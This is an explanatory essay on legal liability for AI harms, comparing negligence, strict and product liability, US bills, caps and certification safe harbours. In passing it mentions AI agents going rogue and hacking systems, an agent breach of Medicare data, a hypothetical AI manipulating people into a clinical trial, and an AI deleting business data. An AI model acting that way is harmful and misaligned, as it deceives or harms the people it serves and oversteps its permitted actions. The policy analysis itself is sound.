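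National law can be enough to make AI developers liable. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected Google's defence that users could check the answers for themselves.

### Proposals in the United States

Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new regulations, but that legal experts doubt existing law covers agents that go rogue. Members of Congress have started drafting bills to fill the gap. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly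 liable for hacking by those agents.

The following week Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them. That would help bystanders, for whom the economic case for liability is strongest. Lawmakers circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill, so the details may change.

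The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written two more detailed model bills for legislators to adopt. One is the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The other is a strict liability bill, which the institute summarises in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026).

| | Product liability bill | Strict liability bill |
|---|---|---|
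| What a victim must prove | A defect that caused harm | That the model caused a catastrophe |
| Harm covered | Whatever the state's product law covers | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or major disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Who pays | Developers, distributors and deployers | Developers only |
| Which developers | Those that train with more than about 10²⁶ computing operations, or that control a sufficiently capable model | Those whose models are both sufficiently capable and trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
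| Published model weights | The developer stays liable after changes it should have expected | The developer is liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years |

Under both bills, a developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own. To decide whether a model was defective, courts applying the product bill would consider how well the developer had tested it, how securely the developer had stored it, and whether a person could realistically have stopped it. Courts ask similar questions in negligence cases. The strict liability bill avoids these questions only for catastrophes, so Services Australia would have received nothing under it.

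### The case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If a driver hits someone with a large SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting. It doesn't ask whether the trip was worth the risk, or whether the driver needed such a big car. Similarly, Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?*, a court would ask whether an AI developer had run the standard tests, but probably not whether it should have released the model at all.

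In 2024 Anthropic suggested to California legislators that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice. Weil objects that nobody yet knows how to make powerful models reliably safe, so best practice may not be good enough. Victims and judges also can't see everything a developer knows, but strict liability would give the developer a reason to act on all of it.

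Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence law. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to take. A court could treat the release of a dangerous model the same way. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by claiming its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

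This answers part of Weil's objection. A jury can find a developer liable for a reckless release, but it would struggle to decide closer cases, such as whether a useful model should have stayed in testing for another three months. Strict liability leaves that decision to the developer and makes it pay for the harm if it chooses badly.

Ramakrishnan's other objection is that developers collect only part of the value their models create. If a model helps scientists find a cure, most of the benefit goes to patients. A developer that paid for all the harm but received only some of the benefit might hold back models that would do more good than harm. Weil responds to worries about innovation by arguing that if a model's benefits outweigh its risks, customers should be willing to pay a price that covers the risks. But this holds only for benefits that go to customers.

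#### A developer with $5 billion

The two also disagree about accidents too large for a developer to pay for. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that could do $200 billion of damage, and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns show the cost of each programme plus the expected damage, first for society and then for the developer under strict liability.

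| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Total cost to developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic programme. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives it a reason to do more, because extra care might persuade a jury to find it not liable. This is true if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, since the developer will then spend $50 million on that programme to avoid a total cost of $60 million. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, which is best for society, the developer will save money by choosing the basic one and risking liability.

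With these numbers, a developer needs about $30 billion in assets before the comprehensive programme is worth its cost under negligence, and about $37.5 billion under strict liability. Anthropic has far more than either. For an accident of this size, the choice between the two rules would matter much more for mid-sized developers than for the leaders.

#### Charging for near misses

Weil would use punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to address disasters too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial, and the system manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. The same tendency to deceive could have caused a much larger disaster in another system, so Weil would make the defendant pay for that risk as well as for the injuries.

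If near misses are N times as common as the disasters they warn of, and a disaster does harm H, each near miss has to cost the developer an extra

H / N

A developer would be charged $16 billion for each near miss of another $16 trillion pandemic if there are 1,000 near misses for every disaster. Anthropic could pay that. If there are only ten, the charge would be $1.6 trillion, which is more than any developer could pay. Weil acknowledges that the idea works only if near misses are common.

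Nobody knows how common they are, and a court would have to estimate both N and H. American law also limits punitive damages, which usually require malice or reckless indifference. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A near miss that did $1 million of harm could therefore rarely lead to more than about $9 million in punitive damages, a tiny fraction of what the formula requires.

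Even without these limits, such a system would make it very expensive for a developer to admit a near miss. That could deprive everyone else of the warnings that Weil wants to use.

### When looking for danger creates evidence

A developer that investigates its model's risks creates documents that a victim can use in court. They may show that the model caused the harm and that the company knew it might, in which case the company could have to pay punitive damages. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits can therefore discourage developers from looking for dangers or disclosing them. Makers of toxic chemicals have had the same incentive, but regulators can require them to test and report. Society relies much more heavily on AI developers than on chemical makers to discover the risks of their own products.

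OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing its own agents' runs. Suppose a similar breach did $100 million of harm, and the victims had a 10% chance of tracing it to the developer without its help. If the developer never reviews the runs, it expects to pay $10 million. If it reviews them and reports what it finds, it pays $100 million. A company that cared only about money would skip the review unless the review prevented at least $90 million of future losses.

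Lawsuits also give developers a reason to do some kinds of testing. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of a model into one week. OpenAI denies acting carelessly, and its main evidence is the testing it did. A developer that had done no tests would have had a much weaker defence. The net effect on testing is uncertain, but tests before release help a developer's defence more than a search for harm that has already happened.

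Under strict liability, developers would still have a reason to hide evidence. They would have less reason to hide evidence of carelessness, since victims would no longer need to prove it, but more reason to hide evidence that their models had caused harm. Negligence cases can also reveal a company's internal decisions, as the allegations about OpenAI's testing did. If victims could win without proving fault, their lawyers would have less reason to investigate those decisions.

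Ramakrishnan suggests several laws that would make ignorance more expensive:

- A developer that had failed to look for a harm, or to disclose it, would pay extra damages.
- So would one that had not hired independent experts to investigate its risks.
- After a catastrophe, directors who had not brought in such experts would be personally liable.
- A developer could face penalties for leaving out a precaution that a comparable rival used.

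Extra damages work poorly when discovery is unlikely. In the example above, the developer would have to expect damages of $1 billion if caught, ten times the harm, for hiding the harm to cost as much as disclosing it. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, recommends making disclosure less risky by giving legal protection to incident reports that developers promptly send to a federal agency, though victims could still sue using other evidence. The Future of Life Institute's product bill would require developers to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could assume that any missing records were unfavorable to the developer.

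None of these rules is as reliable as an inspector with legal powers would be at making a company investigate a danger it would rather not know about. Ramakrishnan wrote in 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI for the time being, but by 2026, with dangerous capabilities emerging, had concluded that independent bodies must also check developers' work before anyone gets hurt.

### Would only the richest developers survive?

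Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups, warns that badly designed rules could create a "liability cartel" of companies rich enough to survive a stream of lawsuits. It points out that many startups don't employ even one lawyer. The firm has an interest in the outcome and gives no figures, but its claim can be tested by separating the costs that grow with a developer's sales from those that don't.

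| Cost | What makes it grow | Effect on a small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests and records | Mostly the number of models | Large share of sales |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Mostly the number of different kinds of claim | Large share of sales |
| Damages for ordinary accidents | Use of the model | Same share of sales as for a large developer |
| Damages for disasters | Use of the model, but only up to the developer's assets | Smaller share of sales than for a large developer |

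If a developer with $50 million in annual sales and one with $50 billion each spent $5 million a year on tests and lawyers, that would be 10% of the smaller developer's sales and 0.01% of the larger one's.

Liability for disasters would cost a small developer a smaller share of its sales than a large one, because the small developer can't pay more than it owns. Suppose the large developer has a 1 in 100 chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm, which costs it an average of 0.2% of its sales. The small one has a thousandth of the use and risk. With only $100 million in assets, it would also pay just a hundredth of the damage, so its average cost is 0.002% of sales. Compared with paying the large developer's rate, that saves it about $100,000 a year, which is far less than the fixed costs, so the small developer is still worse off overall.

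Liability can hurt small developers most, but the size of the effect depends on the rule. Negligence and product liability cases both involve long arguments about what the developer did and should have done, which raise fixed costs. Strict liability replaces some of that legal expense with damages, which grow with use. It could therefore cost the industry more in total but put small developers at less of a disadvantage.

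#### Staying just below the line

Lawmakers often exempt small companies to protect competition. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If crossing such a threshold cost a developer $30 million a year, and the developer kept 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it would need another $150 million in sales to cover that cost. A developer that could reach only $600 million would make more profit by staying just below $500 million.

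Companies respond to regulatory thresholds. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusual number of French firms just below 50 employees, where many labour regulations begin. AI developers that are growing several-fold a year would lose too much by staying below a threshold, so the effect should be strongest among slower-growing ones. Lawmakers can weaken it by phasing in the duties.

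A fixed threshold based on computing power, such as 10²⁶ operations, can miss dangerous models as algorithms improve. A developer could also plan its training to finish just under the limit. The Future of Life Institute's product bill avoids these problems by covering any sufficiently capable model, regardless of the computing power used, but small developers then can't be sure they are exempt.

The harm thresholds in the strict liability bill may also work as a size threshold, because they count harm from a single event or over any 12 months. Suppose two medical chatbots each cause one death a year per million users. The one with 200 million users causes 200 deaths a year and the one with 10 million causes 10. If courts added up unrelated deaths, only the larger developer would be strictly liable, even though its chatbot was no more dangerous per user.

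#### When leaders face more pressure than newcomers

Entering the market can be easier for new companies if they face less pressure to make their AI safe than established companies do. *Safety versus performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2025) models an established company that must make its AI safe to protect its reputation, and a newcomer that attracts less attention. Training for safety somewhat reduces the performance of the established company's AI, so the newcomer can match that performance with less data.

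If an established company's safety training makes its model less accurate, a newcomer without that training can match it with less data. As a simplified example, suppose a model's error rate, in percent, is 1,000/√N, where N is the number of training examples. An established company with a million examples would have an error rate of 1%, but its safety training adds a percentage point, raising the rate to 2%. The newcomer would reach 2% with only 250,000 examples. Even with unlimited data, the established company's error rate would not fall below 1%, which the newcomer could match with a million examples.

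The result applies to liability only by analogy, since the pressure in the model comes from reputation. It also doesn't establish whether entry is good. The newcomer enters the market by making its product less safe, much as a judgment-proof company, which can't pay damages, undercuts one that can. This advantage shrinks when safety and performance go together, because the established company then gives up less performance to be safe. Holding both companies to the same safety rules would remove the advantage, but would bring back the problem of fixed costs.

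### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't take them back. If it later finds a flaw, it can release a better version but can't make anyone use it. Other people can remove the safeguards, and nobody keeps a central record of what the copies do.

Releasing a model for download makes it harder to prove a case against the developer. If a criminal uses a model on the developer's own servers to plan a cyberattack, the developer's logs may contain evidence of it, but the developer has no such logs for a downloaded copy. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer worried about lawsuits could therefore prefer to release a model for download, even though this is more dangerous. Under negligence, a court might treat that choice as careless, which gives the developer a reason to hesitate. Strict liability doesn't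 depend on carelessness, so it doesn't give the developer that reason.

The rules also depend on whether the publisher has a commercial motive. The European directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and American product liability would probably exclude it too. A company that gives a model away to attract customers for its other products might be liable, while a university that published a similar model would not be, at least under product law.

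Where liability applies, it can easily discourage developers from releasing free models. Suppose a model with 100 million users does an average of 1 cent of harm to bystanders per user each month, or $12 million a year. A company charging each user $20 a month could easily cover that from its revenue. A developer that gives the model away would have no sales revenue to cover it, and a small laboratory might decide not to release the model. Andreessen Horowitz would protect such releases by presuming that users are liable for what the model produces at their request. But many users would be anonymous or unable to pay.

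Discouraging these releases would weaken an important check on concentration. American judgments may not reach Chinese developers, so liability would mainly restrain American ones. Customers and criminals could still download DeepSeek or Qwen. The United States could end up with fewer domestic competitors and almost as much uncontrolled risk.

The risk depends on what the model can do. A six-month-old model that writes advertisements isn't dangerous, but one that can help someone make a biological weapon is, even if the leading models could do it first, because the leading models' developers can block requests and close accounts. A rule limited to foreseeable catastrophes accounts for this difference better than general product liability for every copy. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill takes that approach, although many open-weight models take much less computing to train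 than the leading models and could fall below the bill's computing threshold.

Because of the bill's five-year period, a developer would also have to judge today what strangers might do with its model in five years, with tools that don't exist yet. A large company might accept the risk of misjudging this for the sake of its other businesses, but a small one might not.

Weil warns that publishing a powerful model may help other developers catch up, which could push the leaders to release their next models too hastily. If one of those models then hurt someone, the victim could not sue the company whose earlier publication had prompted the hasty release.

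### Would developers turn hospitals away?

DuPont stopped supplying implant makers because the lawsuits cost it far more than it could earn from the sales. A model provider could make the same calculation. If a hospital pays $1 million a year for access but adds an average of $1.5 million a year to the provider's legal costs, the provider has to raise the price or refuse the sale. A small medical startup would be easier to refuse than a large hospital chain.

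AI providers have more to lose by refusing medical customers than DuPont did, because medicine could become a large part of their business. They can also monitor how a hospital uses the model and correct mistakes. But wider liability would give them more reason to keep the model out of patient care, even where it would save lives. The hospital might then use an open-weight model, with no provider monitoring it for errors.

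Some suppliers stayed in the implant market because buyers agreed by contract to cover the suppliers' legal costs. Both of the Future of Life Institute's bills would cancel such agreements with frontier developers. This would stop a developer from shifting its legal costs onto a startup that can't fix the model, but it would also remove a bargain that might have persuaded the developer to serve that startup.

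The law that Congress passed to bring suppliers of implant materials back to the market would be a poor model for AI. It protects suppliers that had no part in designing the implant, whereas the way a developer trains an AI model largely determines the advice a patient receives from it.

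## How should liability be split with deployers and users?

Suppose a travel agency pays an AI developer $10 for every thousand conversations its chatbot has with customers, and expects to pay another $4 in damages for the chatbot's mistakes. A new law then makes the developer pay those damages. The developer raises its fee to $14, so the agency still spends $14. The share of a cost that a firm shifts to its customers or suppliers is called pass-through, and here it is 100%. If prices always adjusted like this, lawmakers would have little reason to argue about whether developers or deployers should pay.

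### When the split makes no difference

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy of Sofia University, examines this argument with a model of one developer and several competing deployers. The developer first chooses how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each deployer over the access fee. Each deployer then decides how much safety training to add using its own data, and finally how much to sell.

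In the basic version of Tsoy's model, only deployers pay for accidents. If part of that liability shifts to the developer and the total stays the same, the developer raises its fees to cover it, and neither safety spending nor profits change.

New liability can raise or lower safety spending. Damages for mistakes that more training would prevent give companies a reason to train more. But when no amount of training could prevent a mistake, damages act like a tax that reduces deployers' sales, so any safety improvement pays off on fewer sales.

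The result also depends on what contracts can cover. Tsoy assumes that a liable developer bargains with each deployer over the fee and the deployer's safety training. Without that agreement, a travel agency that no longer paid damages would have less reason to test its chatbot. Real contracts can require testing, but a developer can't easily check how well thousands of customers do it. That is a reason to keep deployers liable for precautions that only they can observe.

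#### Why the developer may still spend too little

The developer pays for safety training before it negotiates its fees, and those fees may recover only part of the training's value to deployers. Suppose training that costs $7 million would save ten deployers $1 million each. If the developer's fees capture half of the savings, it collects $5 million and loses $2 million. The deployers would all gain by paying it $8 million between them, but they negotiate separately.

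In Tsoy's model, deployers make up for some of the developer's underspending. Each adds training until its own product is as safe as it wants, so deployers do more when the developer does less. Their products end up just as safe, but ten companies have each paid for work that the developer could have done once. The underspending makes products less safe only if the deployers add no training of their own.

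In this model, competition between developers would lower the fees without changing safety spending. When a deployer uses an open-weight model, no developer trains it further for them, and the product is generally less safe.

The model covers modest errors, such as bad legal advice from a travel chatbot, but not catastrophes. Its main version also assumes that all deployers have the same costs, so it can't show whether a change in liability would hurt small deployers more than large ones.

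### When weak rules for deployers backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a legal safety minimum that applies only to the deployer can make a product less safe. In their model, a developer builds the AI, a deployer improves it, and the two share the revenue, which rises with the finished product's safety.

The table applies their formulas to a simple case. Each point of safety brings in $100,000, which the companies split equally. Improving the product by x points costs a company $1,000 × x².

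| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 25 points | 25 points | $1.9 million | $1.9 million |
| Deployer must reach 40 points | Nothing | 40 points | $2 million | $0.4 million |
| Developer must reach 50 points and deployer 100 | 50 points | 50 points | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

With no rule, the product reaches 50 points of safety. A minimum of 40 makes it a fifth less safe, because the deployer must now reach 40 even if the developer does nothing, so the developer stops spending on safety. The deployer then loses almost 80% of its profit.

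Demanding standards for both the developer and the deployer work better because each company can rely on the other to do its part. If the law bound only the developer to its 50 points, the deployer would add 25 points instead of 50 and keep the savings. Laufer and colleagues also found that the range of weak standards that backfire widens as the developer's share of the revenue grows. That is a concern in a market with about three leading developers.

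In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a minimum standard for finished products never reduces safety, although a very strict one can make deployers give up AI. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to the earlier model's simpler cost assumptions and lack of competing deployers. Neither paper tests its model against data from real companies.

The backfiring result is about minimum standards, not damages, but a negligence rule that required little care from deployers and none from developers could backfire in a similar way.

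#### Doctors who consult AI less

A 2024 US federal rule bars healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating through their use of clinical algorithms, but it usually doesn't apply to the companies that make the algorithms. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models how this kind of liability affects both the doctor who uses an algorithm and the company that makes it.

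In the model, accuracy costs more for one group of patients, perhaps because there is less data about them. A doctor consults the AI when unsure which of two treatments is right. A doctor who follows its wrong advice about a patient in the disadvantaged group is liable if the AI is less accurate for that group, but not if it is equally accurate for both.

The table uses the paper's formulas, with two equally sized groups and illustrative costs. It shows the doctor's liability for each error as a percentage of the value of a correct treatment.

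| Doctor's liability | Accuracy for advantaged patients | Accuracy for disadvantaged patients | AI use for advantaged patients | AI use for disadvantaged patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 64% | 65% of cases | 27% of cases |
| 10% | 83% | 66% | 65% of cases | 23% of cases |
| 12% | 70% | 70% | 38% of cases | 38% of cases |

Modest liability makes the doctor consult the AI less often for the disadvantaged patients the rule protects. When liability rises above about 11%, the company earns more by making the tool equally accurate for both groups, and the doctor uses it for more of the disadvantaged patients than before. In other examples, use starts to recover before the tool is equally accurate for both groups, because the company improves its accuracy for disadvantaged patients.

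The redesign also makes the tool less accurate for advantaged patients. Luan and colleagues find that a law requiring equal accuracy could leave both groups worse off. One reason is that doctors who earn money from using the AI may use it when it does patients little good.

The model leaves out malpractice, which is probably a bigger worry for most doctors. But it does show a general weakness of deployer liability, which is that such liability influences the developer only through lost sales. A developer will notice if a hospital chain stops using its tool, but it can ignore the loss of a single clinic.

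### When prices can't solve the problem

Bystanders have no contract with the developer or the deployer, so if the law makes them bear a loss, they don't get a lower price in return. Whether the developer or the deployer pays may not matter to the victim, as long as one of them must pay and has the money.

Many small deployers could not pay for the harm they might cause. Suppose a deployer with $1 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of doing $20 million of harm to strangers. If it alone is liable, it expects to pay $10,000 a year, although the expected harm is $200,000. If the developer is liable instead and can pay, the developer will want to charge the deployer the full $200,000 a year or will refuse to serve it.

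A large deployer with the same risk would bear the $200,000 under either rule. Moving liability to the developer therefore removes the small deployer's judgment-proof advantage. That protects strangers, but it could put the small deployer out of business.

Prices can still adjust to the split of liability when a developer has market power. In the earlier model of implant materials, a single supplier with an average legal cost of 0.5 per unit charged 0.75. If the implant makers had to pay the 0.5 themselves, the supplier's most profitable price would be 0.25, so the implant makers would still pay 0.75 in total. Market power is a bigger problem when a developer uses it to write a contract that shifts liability back to a customer who can't pay.

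#### What the labs' contracts say

OpenAI's 2023 terms for business customers and Anthropic's 2024 terms had three similar features:

- They capped most damages at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months.
- The lab promised to defend customers against claims that its service infringed someone's intellectual property.
- Customers had to cover the lab against certain outside claims, such as those over the customer's own data or over use that broke the lab's rules.

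Companies revise such terms often, and large customers can sometimes negotiate better ones.

Suppose a medical startup pays a lab $60,000 a year under terms like these, and a flaw in the model leads to $3 million in claims from patients. The startup could recover about $60,000 from the lab. The promise about intellectual property would not help, because the patients' claims are about injuries. The patients never agreed to the cap, so they could still try to sue the lab directly. But if the startup had broken the lab's rules, the lab might demand that the startup repay whatever the lab owed the patients.

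*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* notes that developers and deployers are usually both corporations, well placed to negotiate over the risks. Its example is Microsoft, which built its Bing chatbot on an OpenAI model. But a startup with a standard contract has much less bargaining power.

### Dividing fault in court

In 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law that divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The rule applies when someone brings a claim under the state's discrimination laws about an important decision that an automated system materially influenced.

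Suppose an unfair hiring tool costs a job applicant $100,000, and a court finds the developer 70% at fault and the employer 30%. If each pays only its own share, the employer owes $30,000. This rule protects a small business from paying for flaws it could not have found. But both companies may need lawyers and experts to argue over the percentages, and the applicant loses $70,000 if the developer is bankrupt or otherwise cannot be made to pay.

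Under joint and several liability, the applicant could collect the full $100,000 from either company. A leading lab would then often have to pay the share of a deployer that had run out of money. If a deployer used a Chinese open-weight model and American courts could not make the developer pay, the deployer would owe the full amount, even if the developer was mostly at fault.

#### How mock jurors assign blame

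When several parties are at fault, American juries often decide how much of the blame each deserves. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* reports an experiment in which 199 people recruited online in the United States each judged two of four short cases. In one, a criminal used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In another, an AI system deleted business data that the victim had failed to back up.

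Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. In 73% of the judgments that blamed it, some of its share of the blame later went to the user, the victim or both, rather than all to the deployer. This is partly because removing one party automatically raises the others' percentages. After adjusting for that, the researchers still found a shift towards the user or victim in 27% of the judgments.

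These shifts can cost a victim a lot of money. One participant first gave the victim 10% of the fault, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%. Without the AI system, the participant gave the victim 25%, the deployer 30% and the user 45%. On a $100,000 loss, if each party paid only its own share and the user had no money, the victim would receive $30,000 under the second split. If the deployer had instead taken on all of the AI system's share, the victim would have received $55,000.

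The researchers also told participants how rules such as joint and several liability would affect the payments. This moved verdicts in the victim's favour by about 4 percentage points on average. Only 3.9% of judgments crossed a threshold that changed who could collect, compared with 2.3% in the comparison group. The researchers concluded that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault just to make a company pay.

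The study recommends joint and several liability for deployers and users who fail to take reasonable care with generative AI. That would help victims when the user can't pay, but not when jurors shift the blame to the victims. The study is a limited guide to real trials because its participants read short descriptions without hearing from lawyers or other jurors. The participants also were not asked to divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer.

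### What careless users can prevent

In the case of the deleted data, a backup would have protected the victim, but the AI system could also have asked for confirmation before deleting anything. Suppose a confirmation step costs the developer $2 million and prevents an average loss of $30 for each of a million users, or $30 million in total. Users couldn't add that step to the model themselves. A backup might cost a user $40 a year and prevent $200 of losses, but the developer can't make users keep one.

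If the developer paid in full for every deleted file, users would have less reason to keep backups, and Services Australia would have less reason to repair its portal. If users bore every loss, the developer would have less reason to add the confirmation step. Making the developer pay for damage caused by a defect, but pay less when the user was careless, gives both a reason to prevent losses.

A careless user can also hurt someone else. The café owner who kept waiters' tips on the MyCity chatbot's advice could have checked the law, but New York City could have corrected the chatbot for every café owner at once. It makes sense for both the owner and the city to owe the waiters something. Courts could reasonably expect more checking from a lawyer or doctor than from a customer with no training, because professionals can better spot a wrong answer.

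### Criminals and the Senate's proposal

A person who deliberately uses AI to commit a crime deserves most of the blame, but making that person pay may do little to prevent the crime. Suppose 100 of a model's million users are fraudsters who each steal $50,000 a year, or $5 million in total. Police catch few of them, and those they catch have little money left to repay victims. A $1 million monitoring system would stop 60% of the fraud and save victims $3 million a year. The developer has a direct financial reason to buy the system only if it must pay for some of the victims' losses.

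Unlike negligence, strict liability would make even a developer with good monitoring pay for the remaining $2 million of fraud, or only $2 per user. The cost could be much higher for a model that helps with computer security, and the developer might then turn away honest security researchers because their requests look like a hacker's.

In September 2026, senators from both parties pushed to hold the makers and users of advanced AI liable for its misuse. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that the senators wanted civil and criminal liability and argued that it would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

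The day before the Senate hearing, Senator Josh Hawley announced plans for the bill that he later introduced with Senator Chris Murphy. The proposal would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Criminal penalties for hacking would apply to AI companies, and to users who deployed an agent to commit crimes.

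Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. A small deployer that made an honest mistake would probably owe nothing under that standard, though it could still face a negligence claim under state law. Hawley gave the example of an AI product that crashes a hospital's emergency room. To win, the hospital might need internal documents showing that the developer knew about the danger.

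Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that existing tort law could already hold AI companies accountable. He warned that criminal law may be harder to use, because hacking laws can require proof of intent and were written with human offenders in mind. A user who orders an agent to hack into a bank intends the crime, but if the agent does so while carrying out a harmless task, no one may have intended it. Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, which would avoid the problem of proving intent in civil cases.

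### Which split suits which harm?

The best split depends mainly on who can prevent the harm and who can pay for it.

| Harm | Who should pay | Effect on small deployers |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the model that affects many products | The developer | Higher fees, but less testing and fewer legal costs of their own |
| A deployer's mistake that hurts a stranger | The deployer, with the developer covering what it can't pay | Higher fees or demands for proof that they can pay |
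| A business customer's own financial loss | Whichever company accepted the risk by contract | Little protection if they have to accept standard terms |
| Careless use | The user, and any company whose product made the mistake likely | Some cost for warnings and safeguards |
| Deliberate misuse | The criminal, and any company that left out reasonable safeguards | Some cost for monitoring, mostly in risky fields |

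Small deployers have the most to gain from making developers responsible for flaws that many products share. Suppose 1,000 deployers, each with $2 million in annual sales, use the same model. If each deployer spends $150,000 a year testing the model for the same flaws, the tests cost it 7.5% of its sales. If the developer does the tests once for $5 million and divides the cost equally, each deployer pays $5,000.

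Making the developer cover a deployer's unpaid damages is harder on small deployers than on large ones. The developer would have to judge how risky each customer is, and checking a startup may cost almost as much as checking a large hospital chain. If the check costs $20,000 and the startup would bring in $10,000 a year in profit, the developer may turn it away without finding out whether its product is safe.

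## Would caps and safe harbours help new firms or incumbents?

Suppose fraudsters use an AI model to steal $200 million, and a court finds the developer half at fault because it ignored obvious warnings. The developer owes the victims $100 million. A cap would reduce that bill, and a safe harbour would remove it if the developer had met an approved standard. Because most American tort law is state law, federal pre-emption could go further and block the claims against every developer, even those that had not met the standard.

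### Who gains from a cap

Take a developer with assets W that has a yearly chance p of causing an accident that does harm H. If the law caps damages at C, which is less than H, the developer saves an average of

p × [min(W, H) − min(W, C)]

A developer whose assets are below the cap saves nothing, because it could never have paid more than the cap. The table shows a $20 billion accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, under a cap of $1 billion.

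| Developer's assets | Expected damages without a cap | Expected damages with a cap | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50,000 | $50,000 | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| $200 billion | $20 million | $1 million | $19 million |

The cap also shrinks the cost advantage that the smallest developer gets from being judgment-proof. The richest developer's expected damages fall from 400 times the smallest developer's to 20 times.

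New entrants can be large, though. The cap on nuclear liability mattered to companies such as General Electric because they had other businesses to lose. A cap on AI damages might encourage a rich company from another industry to start training frontier models, but it would do little for a startup.

Lawmakers could help startups by setting the cap as a share of revenue. If the cap were 10% of revenue and the smallest developer in the table had revenue of $20 million, it would owe at most $2 million, and an accident might not bankrupt it. But its victims would collect $2 million instead of $50 million, and it would have much less reason to be careful.

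### Dean Ball's certification plan

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out a detailed plan for an AI safe harbour. Ball, a policy analyst, also writes the Hyperdimensional newsletter. The plan works like this:

1. A government commission licenses private certifiers that have technical expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
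2. Each certifier writes and publishes its own safety and security standards. The commission checks that the certifier is competent but has no broad power to make rules.
3. A developer can choose to join a certifier, which audits it once a year.
4. While the developer is certified, victims cannot bring tort claims against it for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier finds that it has broken the standards.

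Victims of an incident like the Medicare breach could still sue, because OpenAI was running the agent itself. The plan mainly removes claims that a developer was careless about misuse. Even the developer in the fraud example might lose its protection if a court decided that ignoring obvious warnings was reckless.

Ball mainly argues that AI will be a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone network. A power company may have to pay if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but fraud victims cannot sue the phone company whose network the fraudster used. Ball also expects lawyers to pursue the richest company involved, even if another is more to blame. For example, the AI agent Manus, made by a Chinese startup, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue.

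The comparison with telephones has limits because an AI model may write the fraudster's words, which a phone company only carries, and the model's developer can train it to refuse. Phone and power companies are also heavily regulated, as Ball acknowledges, so their protection from lawsuits came with other controls.

#### Could certifiers compete by being lenient?

Certifiers would compete for developers' business, which would give them a reason to be lenient with their clients. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the sellers of mortgage securities paid for the ratings.

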